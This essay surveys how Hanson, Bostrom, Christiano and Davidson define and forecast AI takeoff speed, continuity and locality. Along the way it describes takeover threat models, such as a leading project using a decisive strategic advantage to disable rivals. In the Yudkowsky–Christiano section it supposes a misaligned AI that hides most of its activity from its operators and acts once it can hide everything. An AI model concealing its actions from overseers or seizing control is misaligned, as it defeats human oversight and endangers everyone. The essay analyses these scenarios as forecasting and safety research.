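Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about one system's growth relative to everyone else's. Hanson doubts a scenario in which a small team starts with one AI whose resources are "tiny on a global scale", finds a big innovation in the AI's architecture and pulls rapidly ahead (*The Age of Em*, quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). In his 2023 post *AI risk again*, he describes the end point as a venture "more powerful than the entire rest of the world put together".

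Fast growth alone does not let one firm outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a firm produces 0.01% of world output, and its output and the world's both double every month. After a year the firm is 4,096 times as large, but its share is still 0.01%. To match the rest of the world, it would need about thirteen more doublings than everyone else. Hanson asks where those extra doublings would come from.

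In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that develops tools for improving its own tools, keeps the best ones to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to attempting this. Engelbart's team built the computer mouse and an early hypertext system in the 1960s and deliberately used its tools to make better ones. As Hanson and Yudkowsky discuss, Engelbart saw the potential of computers long before most people did, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson attributed this to effective tools needing thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

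In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said that academic fields may boil down to simple essences, but that organisms and industries progress through lots of little things. He expected intelligence to be like organisms and industries, but said that examples of a single innovation greatly improving a system's performance could change his view.

Trade and copying would then keep competitors close together. When firms buy inputs from one another, a winner's gains also reach its suppliers. When they use common standards and information leaks, rivals can copy the leader. Hanson thought information leaking more easily was the main reason farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than the origin of life, when one form seems to have eliminated every other. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart lacked strong enough recursion. The failure of Engelbart's team is thin evidence about AI,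 because the team's tools still needed people to do the thinking.

Another difficulty comes from Hanson's own account of history, in which farming began with a few people out of about four million and their communities soon made up most of the world's population. A small group with a head start in a new growth mode can therefore displace nearly everyone else. Hanson answers in *AI risk again* that large parts of the relevant world "exploded together" in past transitions. This makes a takeover by one company look unlikely, but it is much less reassuring for a country or people that adopts the new growth mode late.

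Hanson argues in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities across the board, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare. A reader pointed out that the first two seem correlated, since an ability to improve itself might make an AI's progress both broad and lumpy. Multiplying the three small probabilities together may therefore be a mistake, though secrecy is more clearly a separate requirement.

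### A smooth change that breaks the trend

Whether a change of growth mode counts as continuous depends on the baseline. During the industrial revolution, the doubling time of world output fell from about 900 years to about 15, a sixtyfold speed-up. If that speed-up had been spread evenly over two centuries, each year's growth rate would have been about 1.02 times the previous year's. Output would then have reached the level forecast from the previous year's growth rate about a week early.

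By the end of the transition from farming to industry, one year brought as much growth as sixty years at the farming-era rate. AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress, and on that measure, that year is a jump of 59 years ahead of the farming-era trend.

The next transition would follow the same pattern in less time. In the 2008 article, Hanson calculated that if the transition were proportionally as gradual as the industrial revolution, output would be doubling annually within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Within two more years, it might grow a millionfold. That is twenty doublings, or 300 years of growth at the present rate, though output would still rise from week to week without a single leap.

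Hanson rejected the hyperbolic baseline, which would make such an acceleration unsurprising, because it fitted his data much worse and reached infinite output in 2004. Someone who accepts his growth modes would expect another switch eventually but wouldn't know when. In 2008 he called the coming change a "societal discontinuity".

Switches can also differ in sharpness. Hanson combined the old economy x and the new economy y with the formula

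output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the two add up. A higher value makes the switch sharper, and a value near zero makes it very slow. His estimates were 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He suggested that farmers and hunters had competed for the same land and labour, whereas industry and farming had helped each other. If so, the switch to an economy of machines that replace human workers might resemble the sharper switch to farming more than the switch to industry. The illustration in his growth-modes paper uses the industrial value, which makes the switch more gradual, and the economy still grows more within six years than in the previous two million.

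### If AI comes from machine learning

In 2008 Hanson guessed that copying the brain was the best chance for human-level machine intelligence within a century. That guess now looks wrong, since today's most capable systems come from machine learning. In *AI risk again*, he still mentions emulations but allows for AI in "more alien forms".

Much of Hanson's argument doesn't depend on ems. The historical pattern concerns output, whatever technology drives it, and the 1998 growth model covers any machine that can do human jobs. A trained model is also far easier to copy than a human worker. Hanson added in 2023 that a fully automated factory could already double in a few months, which suggests that physical production might keep up.

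The order in which machines take over jobs changes most. Hanson compared jobs to a landscape and machines' abilities to a rising sea. Because ems would be about as good as people at most tasks, a small rise would flood a wide plateau of jobs at once. Machine learning is more uneven, and it may automate some work long before other work that people find about as hard. The 1998 paper already allowed for gradual automation. In one example, machines go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years, assuming that output per person grows by 22% a year over that period.

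The jobs left to humans matter more than Hanson's model implies. If some work stays exclusively human (h = 0.05), his doubling time rises only from 18 months to 27. His equation gives those jobs a fixed weight, however abundant everything else becomes. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. He argues that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links. If Jones is right, the growth Hanson describes could still come, but AI with uneven abilities would take longer to produce it.

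In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in capabilities is already happening but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so their forecast is compatible with Hanson's long horizon. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that we should not be confident it will happen. Its list of open questions includes regulation, physical bottlenecks and the pace of automation.

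The case against locality is in more doubt. Machine learning stores many small pieces of knowledge in one trained model, which its developer can keep private. So even if intelligence consists of thousands of details, as Hanson believes, one company might hold them all. But rivals can learn from much of the same data and published research. Hanson also reassured readers in 2023 that chatbots were "especially unlike" the self-improving agents that people feared. That remark is less convincing now that AI does a growing share of AI development, though none of this shows that one project can outgrow the rest of the world.

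### Hanson's placement

Hanson's view of takeoff is firmly global rather than local, at least when "local" means confined to a single venture. He expects growth to be uneven and doesn't claim that every country would share in it equally. Hanania introduced him in the 2023 piece *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* as thinking it highly unlikely that a fast AI takeoff will end the world.

In *AI risk again*, Hanson expects the transition to last roughly a decade, after which output may double every few months or faster. He thinks a switch to an even faster mode could plausibly follow within a year or two. A decade is short compared with the centuries of the industrial revolution, but he considers it ample time for ordinary testing to reveal whether AI systems are misaligned. These claims are about impact takeoff, and he gives no comparable figure for the time from human-level AI to superintelligence.

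On continuity, Hanson expects many small innovations and no overnight leap in any one system, followed by economic growth far faster than today's trend would predict. His view is close to a smooth takeoff for someone who follows the economy week by week, though closer to an abrupt one for someone who still expects it to double every fifteen years.

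## Bostrom: takeoff defined by clock time

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom cites Hanson's growth modes but puts little weight on the pattern, because he thinks there are better reasons to take an intelligence explosion seriously than fitting curves to past growth. In his chapter on the "kinetics" of such an explosion, he considers machines rather than economies and asks how long it will take to get from a machine with human-level general intelligence to a radically superintelligent one.

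### Two milestones and three bands

Bostrom measures the time from when an AI system reaches the "human baseline" to when it reaches "strong superintelligence". The human baseline is the intellectual ability of a representative adult who can use the information sources and technology available in a developed country. Strong superintelligence is vastly above humanity's combined intellectual ability. He fixes human ability at roughly 2014 levels in both definitions, so the milestones don't move if people become more capable by using AI. Both milestones are levels of ability, so he is timing capability takeoff.

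He sorts takeoffs into three bands by how long they last, and he describes what people could do in each.

| Takeoff | Duration | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try several approaches in turn, train new experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing institutions and security systems, with little time to build new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing that people have not prepared in advance |

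The boundaries are rough. A takeoff of several weeks falls between two bands in this chapter, but in the next chapter Bostrom counts weeks as fast and "many years" as slow. A takeoff of a year or two, which many people would now call fast, is moderate by his definition.

Bostrom concedes that moderate and fast takeoffs have no precedent, since the Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. He still considers a slow takeoff improbable and explains why with a simple formula.

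### Optimization power and recalcitrance

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If both double, the system's intelligence keeps rising at the same rate.

Bostrom calls the formula "merely qualitative", since nobody has specified how to quantify its terms. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, points out that the formula is also true by definition. The forecast therefore depends entirely on how effort and difficulty change around the human level.

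Bostrom gives several reasons why difficulty might drop there. If programmers have long lacked one key insight, finding it could take an AI from below human level to far above it. An AI might also improve by absorbing knowledge. He imagines a program that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at machine speed, and masters the Library of Congress within weeks. Like Yudkowsky, he points to extra hardware. If the AI ran on a single PC, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much hardware. He calls such unused reserves an "overhang".

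Commenters on *Superintelligence 6* doubted that these reserves would still be unused. They argued that an AI that could read that well would probably have read most of the internet while learning to read, and that a project that could benefit from cheap hardware would already have bought it. One reader suggested that a less capable AI might be unable to use these resources at all, but conceded that this only raises the question of why the ability would appear so suddenly. The development of language models supports the sceptics, since developers train them on enormous amounts of text long before they reach human level. However, Bostrom's argument about reading applies only if the AI had no access to this material earlier or couldn't digest it.

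Bostrom is more confident that effort will increase. Once a system looks promising, its developers will hire more researchers and buy more computing power, and the AI will contribute a growing share of the work. He divides the effort into contributions from the system itself, the rest of its project and the outside world. The "crossover" is the point beyond which the system contributes more than the other two combined. From then on, each gain in the system's ability proportionally increases the effort going into its next improvement.

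But more money and attention may not speed up progress much. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980 but several measures of technical progress barely responded. This was a quick look at one industry, so it is weak evidence.

The crossover is also harder to reach than it may sound. If Google made its search engine 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come only 1.0005 times as fast. An AI that writes code and designs experiments supplies far more of what its developers need, but its contribution still has to exceed everyone else's. Bostrom doesn't estimate how far above the human baseline the crossover would occur.

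Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, but he does not rule out a slow one. One reason is that the first human-level AI might come from a large project already using expensive supercomputers, which would be costly to scale up further.

### Two curves without a jump

Suppose that an AI's intelligence, I, starts at 1, that all the effort to improve it comes from the AI itself, and that this effort equals I. Let the rate constant be 1 per year.

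If recalcitrance stays constant, the formula becomes dI/dt = I. The solution is I = e^t, an exponential curve that doubles about every eight months. If recalcitrance instead falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, dividing I by 1/I gives dI/dt = I². The solution is I = 1/(1 − t), a hyperbolic curve on which each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

| Intelligence reached | Time with constant recalcitrance | Time with falling recalcitrance |
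|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 years | 0.5 years |
| 10 | 2.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 100 | 4.6 years | 0.99 years |
| 1,000 | 6.9 years | 0.999 years |

With falling recalcitrance, the doubling from 500 to 1,000 takes about nine hours.

If 1,000 counts as strong superintelligence, both takeoffs are moderate, even though their curves look different. If the rate constant were 1 per day, they would take about a week and about a day, and both would be fast. The band therefore depends heavily on the rate constant, which the formula doesn't supply. Bostrom suggests that the doubling time could be seconds in some scenarios, but he has no measurements to show which scenario is likely.

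Bostrom's worked example is less extreme. Constant outside effort has been doubling a system's ability every 18 months, with recalcitrance falling as the system improves. At the crossover, the system's own contribution matches the outside effort, and it keeps growing from there. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and ability grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months.

None of these curves contains a jump, because the system passes through every intermediate level. The formula does not require a jump, but it can describe one if recalcitrance collapses for a moment, as it might after someone discovers a missing insight. Bostrom also describes an AI whose general reasoning improves unnoticed until it starts to beat the AI's specialized methods. The growth rate of overall performance then rises abruptly, but performance itself does not jump.

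The shape of the curve also depends on the unit of intelligence. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked whether a computer becomes twice as smart when it calculates twice as many square roots, or whether it gains a fixed amount by forecasting the weather a few days further ahead. Measuring intelligence by the logarithm of I turns the exponential curve into a straight line, but the system still reaches each milestone on the same date. This is an advantage of clock time, provided people can agree on when the system reaches them.

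### From speed to a decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom connects speed to locality by comparing the length of a takeoff with the lead that one project might have over the next. He looked at six races between the United States and the Soviet Union to develop strategically important technologies. The gap between the two countries ranged from one month, for putting a person in space, to 60 months, for missiles with several independently targeted warheads. With a lead in that range, a project whose takeoff lasted a few days would almost certainly finish before its nearest rival had started. A takeoff lasting decades would probably involve several projects at once, while a moderate one could involve one project or several.

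Even projects whose takeoffs overlap may end up far apart. In one of Bostrom's examples, a takeoff takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader is six months ahead, so when it finishes, its rival is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to disable competing projects and take permanent control.

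The example depends on the rival staying six months behind, which is less likely if it can copy the leader's ideas. Bostrom compares competitors to racing cyclists, who shelter from the wind behind the leader but lose that shelter if they drop too far back. Similarly, a project that falls too far behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries. He also thinks an AI could keep secrets better than a human organisation, since its parts need not have interests of their own and no rival could bribe them. That advantage would be limited while people still ran the project.

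All this is an inference about locality, separate from his definition of takeoff speed, which concerns only how long the most advanced system takes to get from one level to another. Bostrom treats the share of the world economy that takes part as a related but distinct question. Many countries could share control of a single joint project that took off in a day. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* presents his case for a decisive strategic advantage as depending mainly on a takeoff of days or even hours. The one-year example shows that he thought a slower takeoff could be enough, though a shorter one strengthens his argument.

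The winning "project" need not be a company. Bostrom expected governments that saw a takeoff coming to try to nationalize any project on their territory that seemed close to it. He also distinguished the people who build a system from those who control it. For example, the scientists and engineers who created the atomic bomb worked under the US military, and ultimately a government accountable to about a tenth of the world's adults. But he did not rule out a small team, or even a lone hacker, making the final breakthrough.

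### The starting line and the clock

An AI can match humans in some abilities before others, so it does not reach human intelligence on a particular day. Bostrom acknowledges in his notes that he drew ability as a single dimension for simplicity and that a system may cross his baselines gradually. He gives the example of a system that reads at the level of a ten-year-old. It thinks much faster than an adult and remembers more but knows far less, and he calls it roughly human-equivalent on balance. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with the philosopher, lists "assuming capabilities arrive together" among the mistakes people make.

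The choice of starting point can move a takeoff from one band to another. On the hyperbolic curve above, going from 1 to 1,000 takes a year, which is moderate. Someone who thinks AI reaches human level only at 100, because some important ability is missing until then, will time the same curve at just over three days and call it fast. Under the strictest standard, there may be no interval to measure. A reader of *Superintelligence 6* argued that a machine whose thinking was as good as a person's would be superintelligent immediately because of its other advantages.

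*Redefining Fast Takeoff*, which proposes replacing clock time with a count of useful safety work, describes a scenario in which developers reach human-level AI by simulating people while preserving their values. They could work so quickly that humanity might stay in full control of a takeoff lasting a few days. This is a serious objection to Bostrom's bands, because he justifies them by the time they leave for a response. The objection is weaker for treaties and elections, which would probably still move at the pace of ordinary people.

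### Bostrom's later work and his placement

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people alive today should want to wait before launching superintelligence. He models a single launch for simplicity, but acknowledges in a footnote that there may be no such moment, only "a more continuous and distributed process of incremental advances". This possibility doesn't change his three bands. He also considers a deliberate pause between AGI being technically ready and being deployed at scale. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years, because safety research moves fastest once researchers can study the real system. That assumes developers can hold back an AGI for that long, which would be impossible in the fast takeoff he described in 2014 unless they had prepared for it.

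Of the three axes, Bostrom defines only speed. In 2014 he leaned towards a takeoff lasting minutes to years, but gave no probabilities for the speed bands. He infers locality from speed and from the size of the leading project's lead, and is confident that one project would dominate only in the case of a fast takeoff. He leaves continuity open, since he specifies no earlier trend against which to measure a jump during takeoff. He does suggest that researchers could seem to be making little progress until a breakthrough reveals that human-level AI is only a few steps away, but that concerns how suddenly a takeoff might begin.

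## Christiano: smooth acceleration that ends in an explosion

Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when AI reaches human level, but Paul Christiano is more interested in the years before that. In his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he contrasts a breakthrough within a small group, which he calls a fast takeoff, with a continuous acceleration across the broader economy or a large firm, which he calls a slow one. This contrast combines continuity with locality, so it leaves out a smooth takeoff inside one small project and a sudden one that reaches everybody at once. A slow takeoff in his sense can still be quite concentrated, because it can happen within a large firm.

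Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely. People can use powerful AI to develop better AI, and he expects this to lead to runaway growth. Unlike Yudkowsky, he argues that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, so AI will already be speeding up research when the explosion arrives.

According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that each doubling of world output would take about half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes four years, that doubling and the infinitely many after it take eight years in total. Output follows the same kind of hyperbolic curve as in the example for Bostrom's formula, with no jump.

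### Why weaker AI should transform the world first

Christiano expects somebody to build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make. He thinks the slightly worse AI would produce almost as much economic growth and almost as great military capabilities. He expects AI that can bring about 50% annual growth to arrive before AI that can bring about 100%, probably by years. He rejects a scenario in which annual growth jumps from 3% to 3,000% without passing through 30%.

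He supports this with an argument about investment. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier, half as much money would have paid for an AI that could merely transform it. Six months of enormous profits would have justified the expense, so somebody would have built the weaker system. The argument holds only if investors recognize the opportunity, and Christiano expects them to see AGI coming and invest heavily.

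In such a world, a twelve-month lead would be hard to gain. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay, Christiano imagined an industry that had invested trillions of dollars in research. Its leading projects would already have made the easy improvements, so one good idea would rarely put anyone far ahead. A long lead would also become more valuable as progress accelerated, giving rivals a strong reason to spend heavily to prevent one. Christiano accepted that someone might still pull ahead.

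Yudkowsky took the gap between chimpanzees and humans as a hint of a threshold, which is awkward for Christiano's view. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve abilities that had never been under much selection pressure, whereas AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap once it set one up, but few companies would make that mistake.

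Yudkowsky replied that human evolution shows that a small addition to a design can produce much wider abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. Developers might find a similar addition before less general AI has time to transform the economy. Christiano's answer gives a good reason not to expect a repeat of the chimpanzee case, but it depends on developers knowing which abilities to aim for.

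He treats other proposed thresholds in a similar way. If AI becomes much more useful once it can learn to do almost anything, developers will accept higher costs or lower speed to get that ability early. The ability would then first appear in a fairly weak system. He also expects that the time companies need to put AI to work will shrink gradually, with intermediate systems taking an intermediate amount of time.

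### What the doubling test measures

Christiano turned his view into a test that other writers have widely adopted. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the two intervals could overlap, any economy that doubled in a year would pass. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

This test measures speed as well as smoothness, and a simple model from Christiano shows why. He used it in a later reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, which argues that AI could develop gradually and still have no major effect on the economy until it was about to transform it. In the model, AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output.

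Suppose human output stays at 1 and AI output multiplies by g each year. If AI output is A at the start of the first one-year doubling, total output rises from 1 + A to 1 + gA. Setting the second figure to twice the first gives

A = 1 ÷ (g − 2)

Four years earlier, AI output was A ÷ g^4, so total output over those four years grew by a factor of

(1 + A) ÷ (1 + A ÷ g^4)

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of total output in the previous four years | Result |
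|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.85-fold | Slow |
| 3 | 1 | 1.98-fold | Just short of slow |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.33-fold | Fast |

AI output follows a smooth exponential trend in all three curves, and only the rate differs. AI takes 5.8 years to get from 1% of human output to the start of the first one-year doubling when g is 2.5, and 2.2 years when g is 5.

If human output stays constant, the boundary is a g of about 2.97. If human output instead grows by 3% a year, a takeoff with a g of 3 has 2.19-fold growth in the previous four years, so it counts as slow. Christiano's version includes human growth, which is why he describes AI output that triples every year as slow.

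The test can also miss a jump. If an economy grew by 20% a year for four years, slightly more than doubling, and then grew a thousandfold overnight, the takeoff would still count as slow. People who use the test to decide whether AI progress will be continuous may therefore get the wrong answer in either direction.

### The record of past doublings

The *Takeoff speeds report* compares successive doubling times of world output, using historical estimates from the researcher David Roodman. A ratio of 2 means output is doubling twice as fast as in the previous row. A ratio of 4 or more would count as a fast takeoff under the report's interpretation of Christiano's test.

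| Year | Ratio to the previous doubling time | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 0.5 | 1,055 |
| 1500 | 2.0 | 539 |
| 1820 | 2.4 | 223 |
| 1870 | 2.7 | 83 |
| 1913 | 2.5 | 33 |
| 1940 | 1.1 | 31 |
| 1962 | 1.2 | 26 |
| 1977 | 1.7 | 15 |
| 2000 | 0.7 | 23 |
| 2019 | 1.2 | 19 |

The largest ratio is 2.7, so even the industrial revolution counts as slow. Output eventually grew far faster than it had under farming, but the acceleration took several doublings. Christiano's guess of a ratio near 2 is typical of the centuries before 1913 and higher than any ratio since. Davidson, the report's author, expected a couple of somewhat sharper steps.

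The possible exceptions are much older. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked whether output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years without having previously doubled within 4,000. In a less certain case, around the beginning of agriculture, output doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, apparently without having previously doubled within 24,000.

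The records for that period are sparse, so AI Impacts extrapolated. Before the later doubling began, output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, a third of the amount needed to double. At that rate, a full doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

A later candidate is the doubling between 1300 and 1600. Output had not doubled in the 1,200 years just before it, but it had doubled in the 1,200 years to AD 1200, so the case does not technically qualify. Output had also fallen between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth looks like recovery.

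The historical record supports Christiano less strongly than the table suggests. The economy has gone through only two great changes of growth rate in the past 10,000 years, and the first, the switch to farming, may have failed his test. That would fit Hanson's estimate that it was much sharper than the switch to industry. But the switch to farming took thousands of years, and estimates of world output in 4000 BC are little more than educated guesses.

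### Whether output is the right thing to watch

Christiano chose world output because he considers it a good indicator of other effects of AI, including large military advantages. Kokotajlo (2020) disagrees in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He thinks this will probably come before growth accelerates noticeably, for example to 9% a year or more.

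He gives several ways this could happen. Speeding up the whole economy may require AI cheap enough to replace workers in many jobs, as well as new factories and years of competition with established firms. Gaining control of a political faction might take only one very capable system, even one that cost a million dollars a day to run. Rival governments might keep their best AI off the market. AI might also improve research tools so quickly that dangerous systems arrive before earlier ones have time to raise output.

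Kokotajlo's argument doesn't depend on any one of these scenarios. If the important abilities all arrive together, takeoff may be too sudden for economic output to change first. If they arrive separately, those that speed up the economy could come before or after the dangerous ones. Either way, output is an unreliable guide to how much time people have left.

Kokotajlo points to European conquest as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output didn't start growing much faster until around 1850. He concludes that the contest over which cultures would dominate the world was largely over before anything unusual appeared in the economic figures.

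Christiano objected to this precedent, and Kokotajlo takes the objection seriously. One reason to doubt the precedent is that, in Roodman's estimates, the doubling time fell from 1,055 years around 1100 to 539 around 1500. Growth was still very slow by modern standards, but it was already speeding up when much of the conquest began.

Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano argued that companies will develop AI products much faster than past products. They could then deploy a system widely enough to raise output in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, noted that technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo required costly reorganisation, which can reduce output at first. This counts against Christiano's view. AI that can do much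 of this reorganisation itself might cause less delay, but the delay would have to shrink a great deal for rising output to give much warning.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* suggested watching the share prices of companies such as Google. Share prices reflect expected profits, so they might rise before output does and give an earlier signal of commercial progress. They would help little if the decisive system were a government secret.

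Kokotajlo argues convincingly that economic output could react too late, but less convincingly that it will. He doesn't assign probabilities to his scenarios, and some of them require an AI that can win a political or military struggle but still can't do much ordinary work. The *Takeoff speeds report* takes a middle position. It uses output as a measure because output is connected with military power and technological progress, but warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities.

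### The exchange with Yudkowsky

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff speeds* section by section and then discussed it with Christiano. Yudkowsky thought the economy would most likely keep growing at about 5% a year, with no year of 3,000% growth, until an AI killed everyone within seconds. If an AI's transformation of the solar system counted as economic output, he was willing to predict that no four-year doubling of output would come before it.

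Yudkowsky accepted that an incredibly powerful AI would have predecessors, but he did not accept that their effects would be nearly as large. For example, a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also expected regulation to keep useful AI out of the economy. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day and then spend years getting permission to sell it. He thought better AI would not remove that delay until it was powerful enough to get around the authorities.

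A misaligned AI might also hide smooth progress by changing its behaviour abruptly after a small gain in ability. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could conceal 95% of what it was doing from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious because it would expect to get caught, but a slightly better system that could conceal everything would act.

Christiano's reply focused on the moment when AI overtakes human researchers. He argued that if AI's contribution grows smoothly, it should overtake them when it is improving about as fast as they are. AI would then take roughly a year to double its impact, rather than weeks. He asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its capability in ten seconds. Similarly, if one AI could go through an intelligence explosion in a day, an AI from years earlier should have been able to do it in a month, and would have started the explosion first.

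From that point, progress could still become extremely fast. Christiano described AI that doubles the productivity of the whole field of AI research, then doubles it again after six months and again after another three. Yudkowsky asked whether slow human steps, such as journal editors approving papers, would prevent this. Christiano answered that he meant overall progress after allowing for all such bottlenecks, and that his prediction would be wrong if people held progress back permanently. He also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to the AI's abilities, and then changed their minds.

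This is a good argument against an explosion that begins at full speed, but it assumes that AI's contribution to research rises smoothly. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress. Christiano proposed tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky thought that would be interesting to know but saw no clear connection to anything important.

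They disagreed about AlphaGo, the program behind Yudkowsky's Go example, for a similar reason. Christiano thought progress had jumped by only a few years, because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had been writing the best programs. He expected fewer such jumps once companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars. He would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research jumped from a total of $100 billion over its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

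Yudkowsky replied that a field can attract a lot of money without much of it going to the right project. The Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first atomic pile were unusual prototypes in much larger fields. Similarly, someone might spend $1 billion on the crucial approach to AI before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. He added that the chipmaker TSMC had an advantage even though its competitors were investing billions. Investment therefore makes a large lead less likely only to the extent that investors know what to fund.

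Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find predictions that would separate their views before a catastrophe. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before then. Yudkowsky didn't rule this out, but agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would fit Christiano's account much better than his own. They eventually gave different odds on when AI would succeed at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is only loosely connected to economic growth. In Yudkowsky's summary, his own story looked like business as usual until a sharp end, while in Christiano's, "things continue smoothly until their smooth growth ends the world smoothly".

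### Later statements and placement

Christiano has never been certain of a slow takeoff. He gave a fast one a 30% chance when he wrote the essay, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* later reported his estimate as about one in three. In his reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, written when he thought revenue from general AI was in the billions of dollars a year, he raised the chance to 40–50%, but almost all of that was for takeoffs close to the boundary of his test. His probability for much more abrupt scenarios, nicknamed "teleportation", had continued to fall, to below 10%. He had come to expect a faster but less abrupt takeoff.

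He thought AI's economic output was already growing more than threefold a year, which would lead to a fast takeoff in his simple model. Several things could slow it down. People and AI may produce more together than they would separately, which would raise output earlier. New computers and large training runs take time and money, so twice as many AI researchers would not double the rate of progress. Rapid growth in investment might also slow once companies were spending tens or hundreds of billions.

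Christiano also saw reasons to expect a faster takeoff. Only a small minority of people work on AI research, but most AI systems might. AI could then speed up its own development once it could do the work of millions of people, long before it could do the work of the billions in the whole economy. Christiano concluded that a takeoff might count as fast or slow depending on how one values AI research relative to other work. He thought a slow takeoff very likely if AI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI transformed the economy.

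On continuity, Christiano expects progress to be smooth relative to a trend that is itself accelerating. On speed, he expected a gap of years between very fast growth and explosive growth, which would usually be a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms. His test concerns impact takeoff and sets no time limit on the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. On locality, he expects the gains to spread well beyond one small project, though not necessarily equally. In 2021 he imagined Google and its peers making up 10–20% of the US economy.

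His 2026 forecast of very rapid progress very soon casts more doubt on the test than on his underlying view of AI research. After years of 3% growth, output would need to grow by about 37% a year for two years to complete a four-year doubling. An AI takeover within six to twelve months, which he now considers possible, would happen before that doubling was complete, even if AI had improved smoothly throughout.

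## Davidson: a model driven by computing power

Tom Davidson accepts Christiano's argument that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly intelligent one, but he thinks it shows only that takeoff will probably be continuous. He points out in the *Takeoff speeds report* that the slightly worse AI could arrive a year earlier or a second earlier. He designed a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model to estimate how long takeoff would last. Epoch AI, a research organisation, coded the model and ran the simulations, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

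### The distance to cross

The model measures AI development in effective compute, the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Davidson assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms reduce the amount needed. His median estimate of the amount needed with 2020 algorithms, adapted from Cotra's comparison of AI with biological brains, is 10^36 arithmetic operations. That is roughly 300 billion times the number used in the largest training run at the time, about 3 × 10^24.

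Davidson's best guess is that AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, would need 10^32 operations, so AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. He calls this ratio the "effective FLOP gap" and thinks it could be as low as 10 or as high as 100 million. He admits that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might account for 5% of tasks, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the world.

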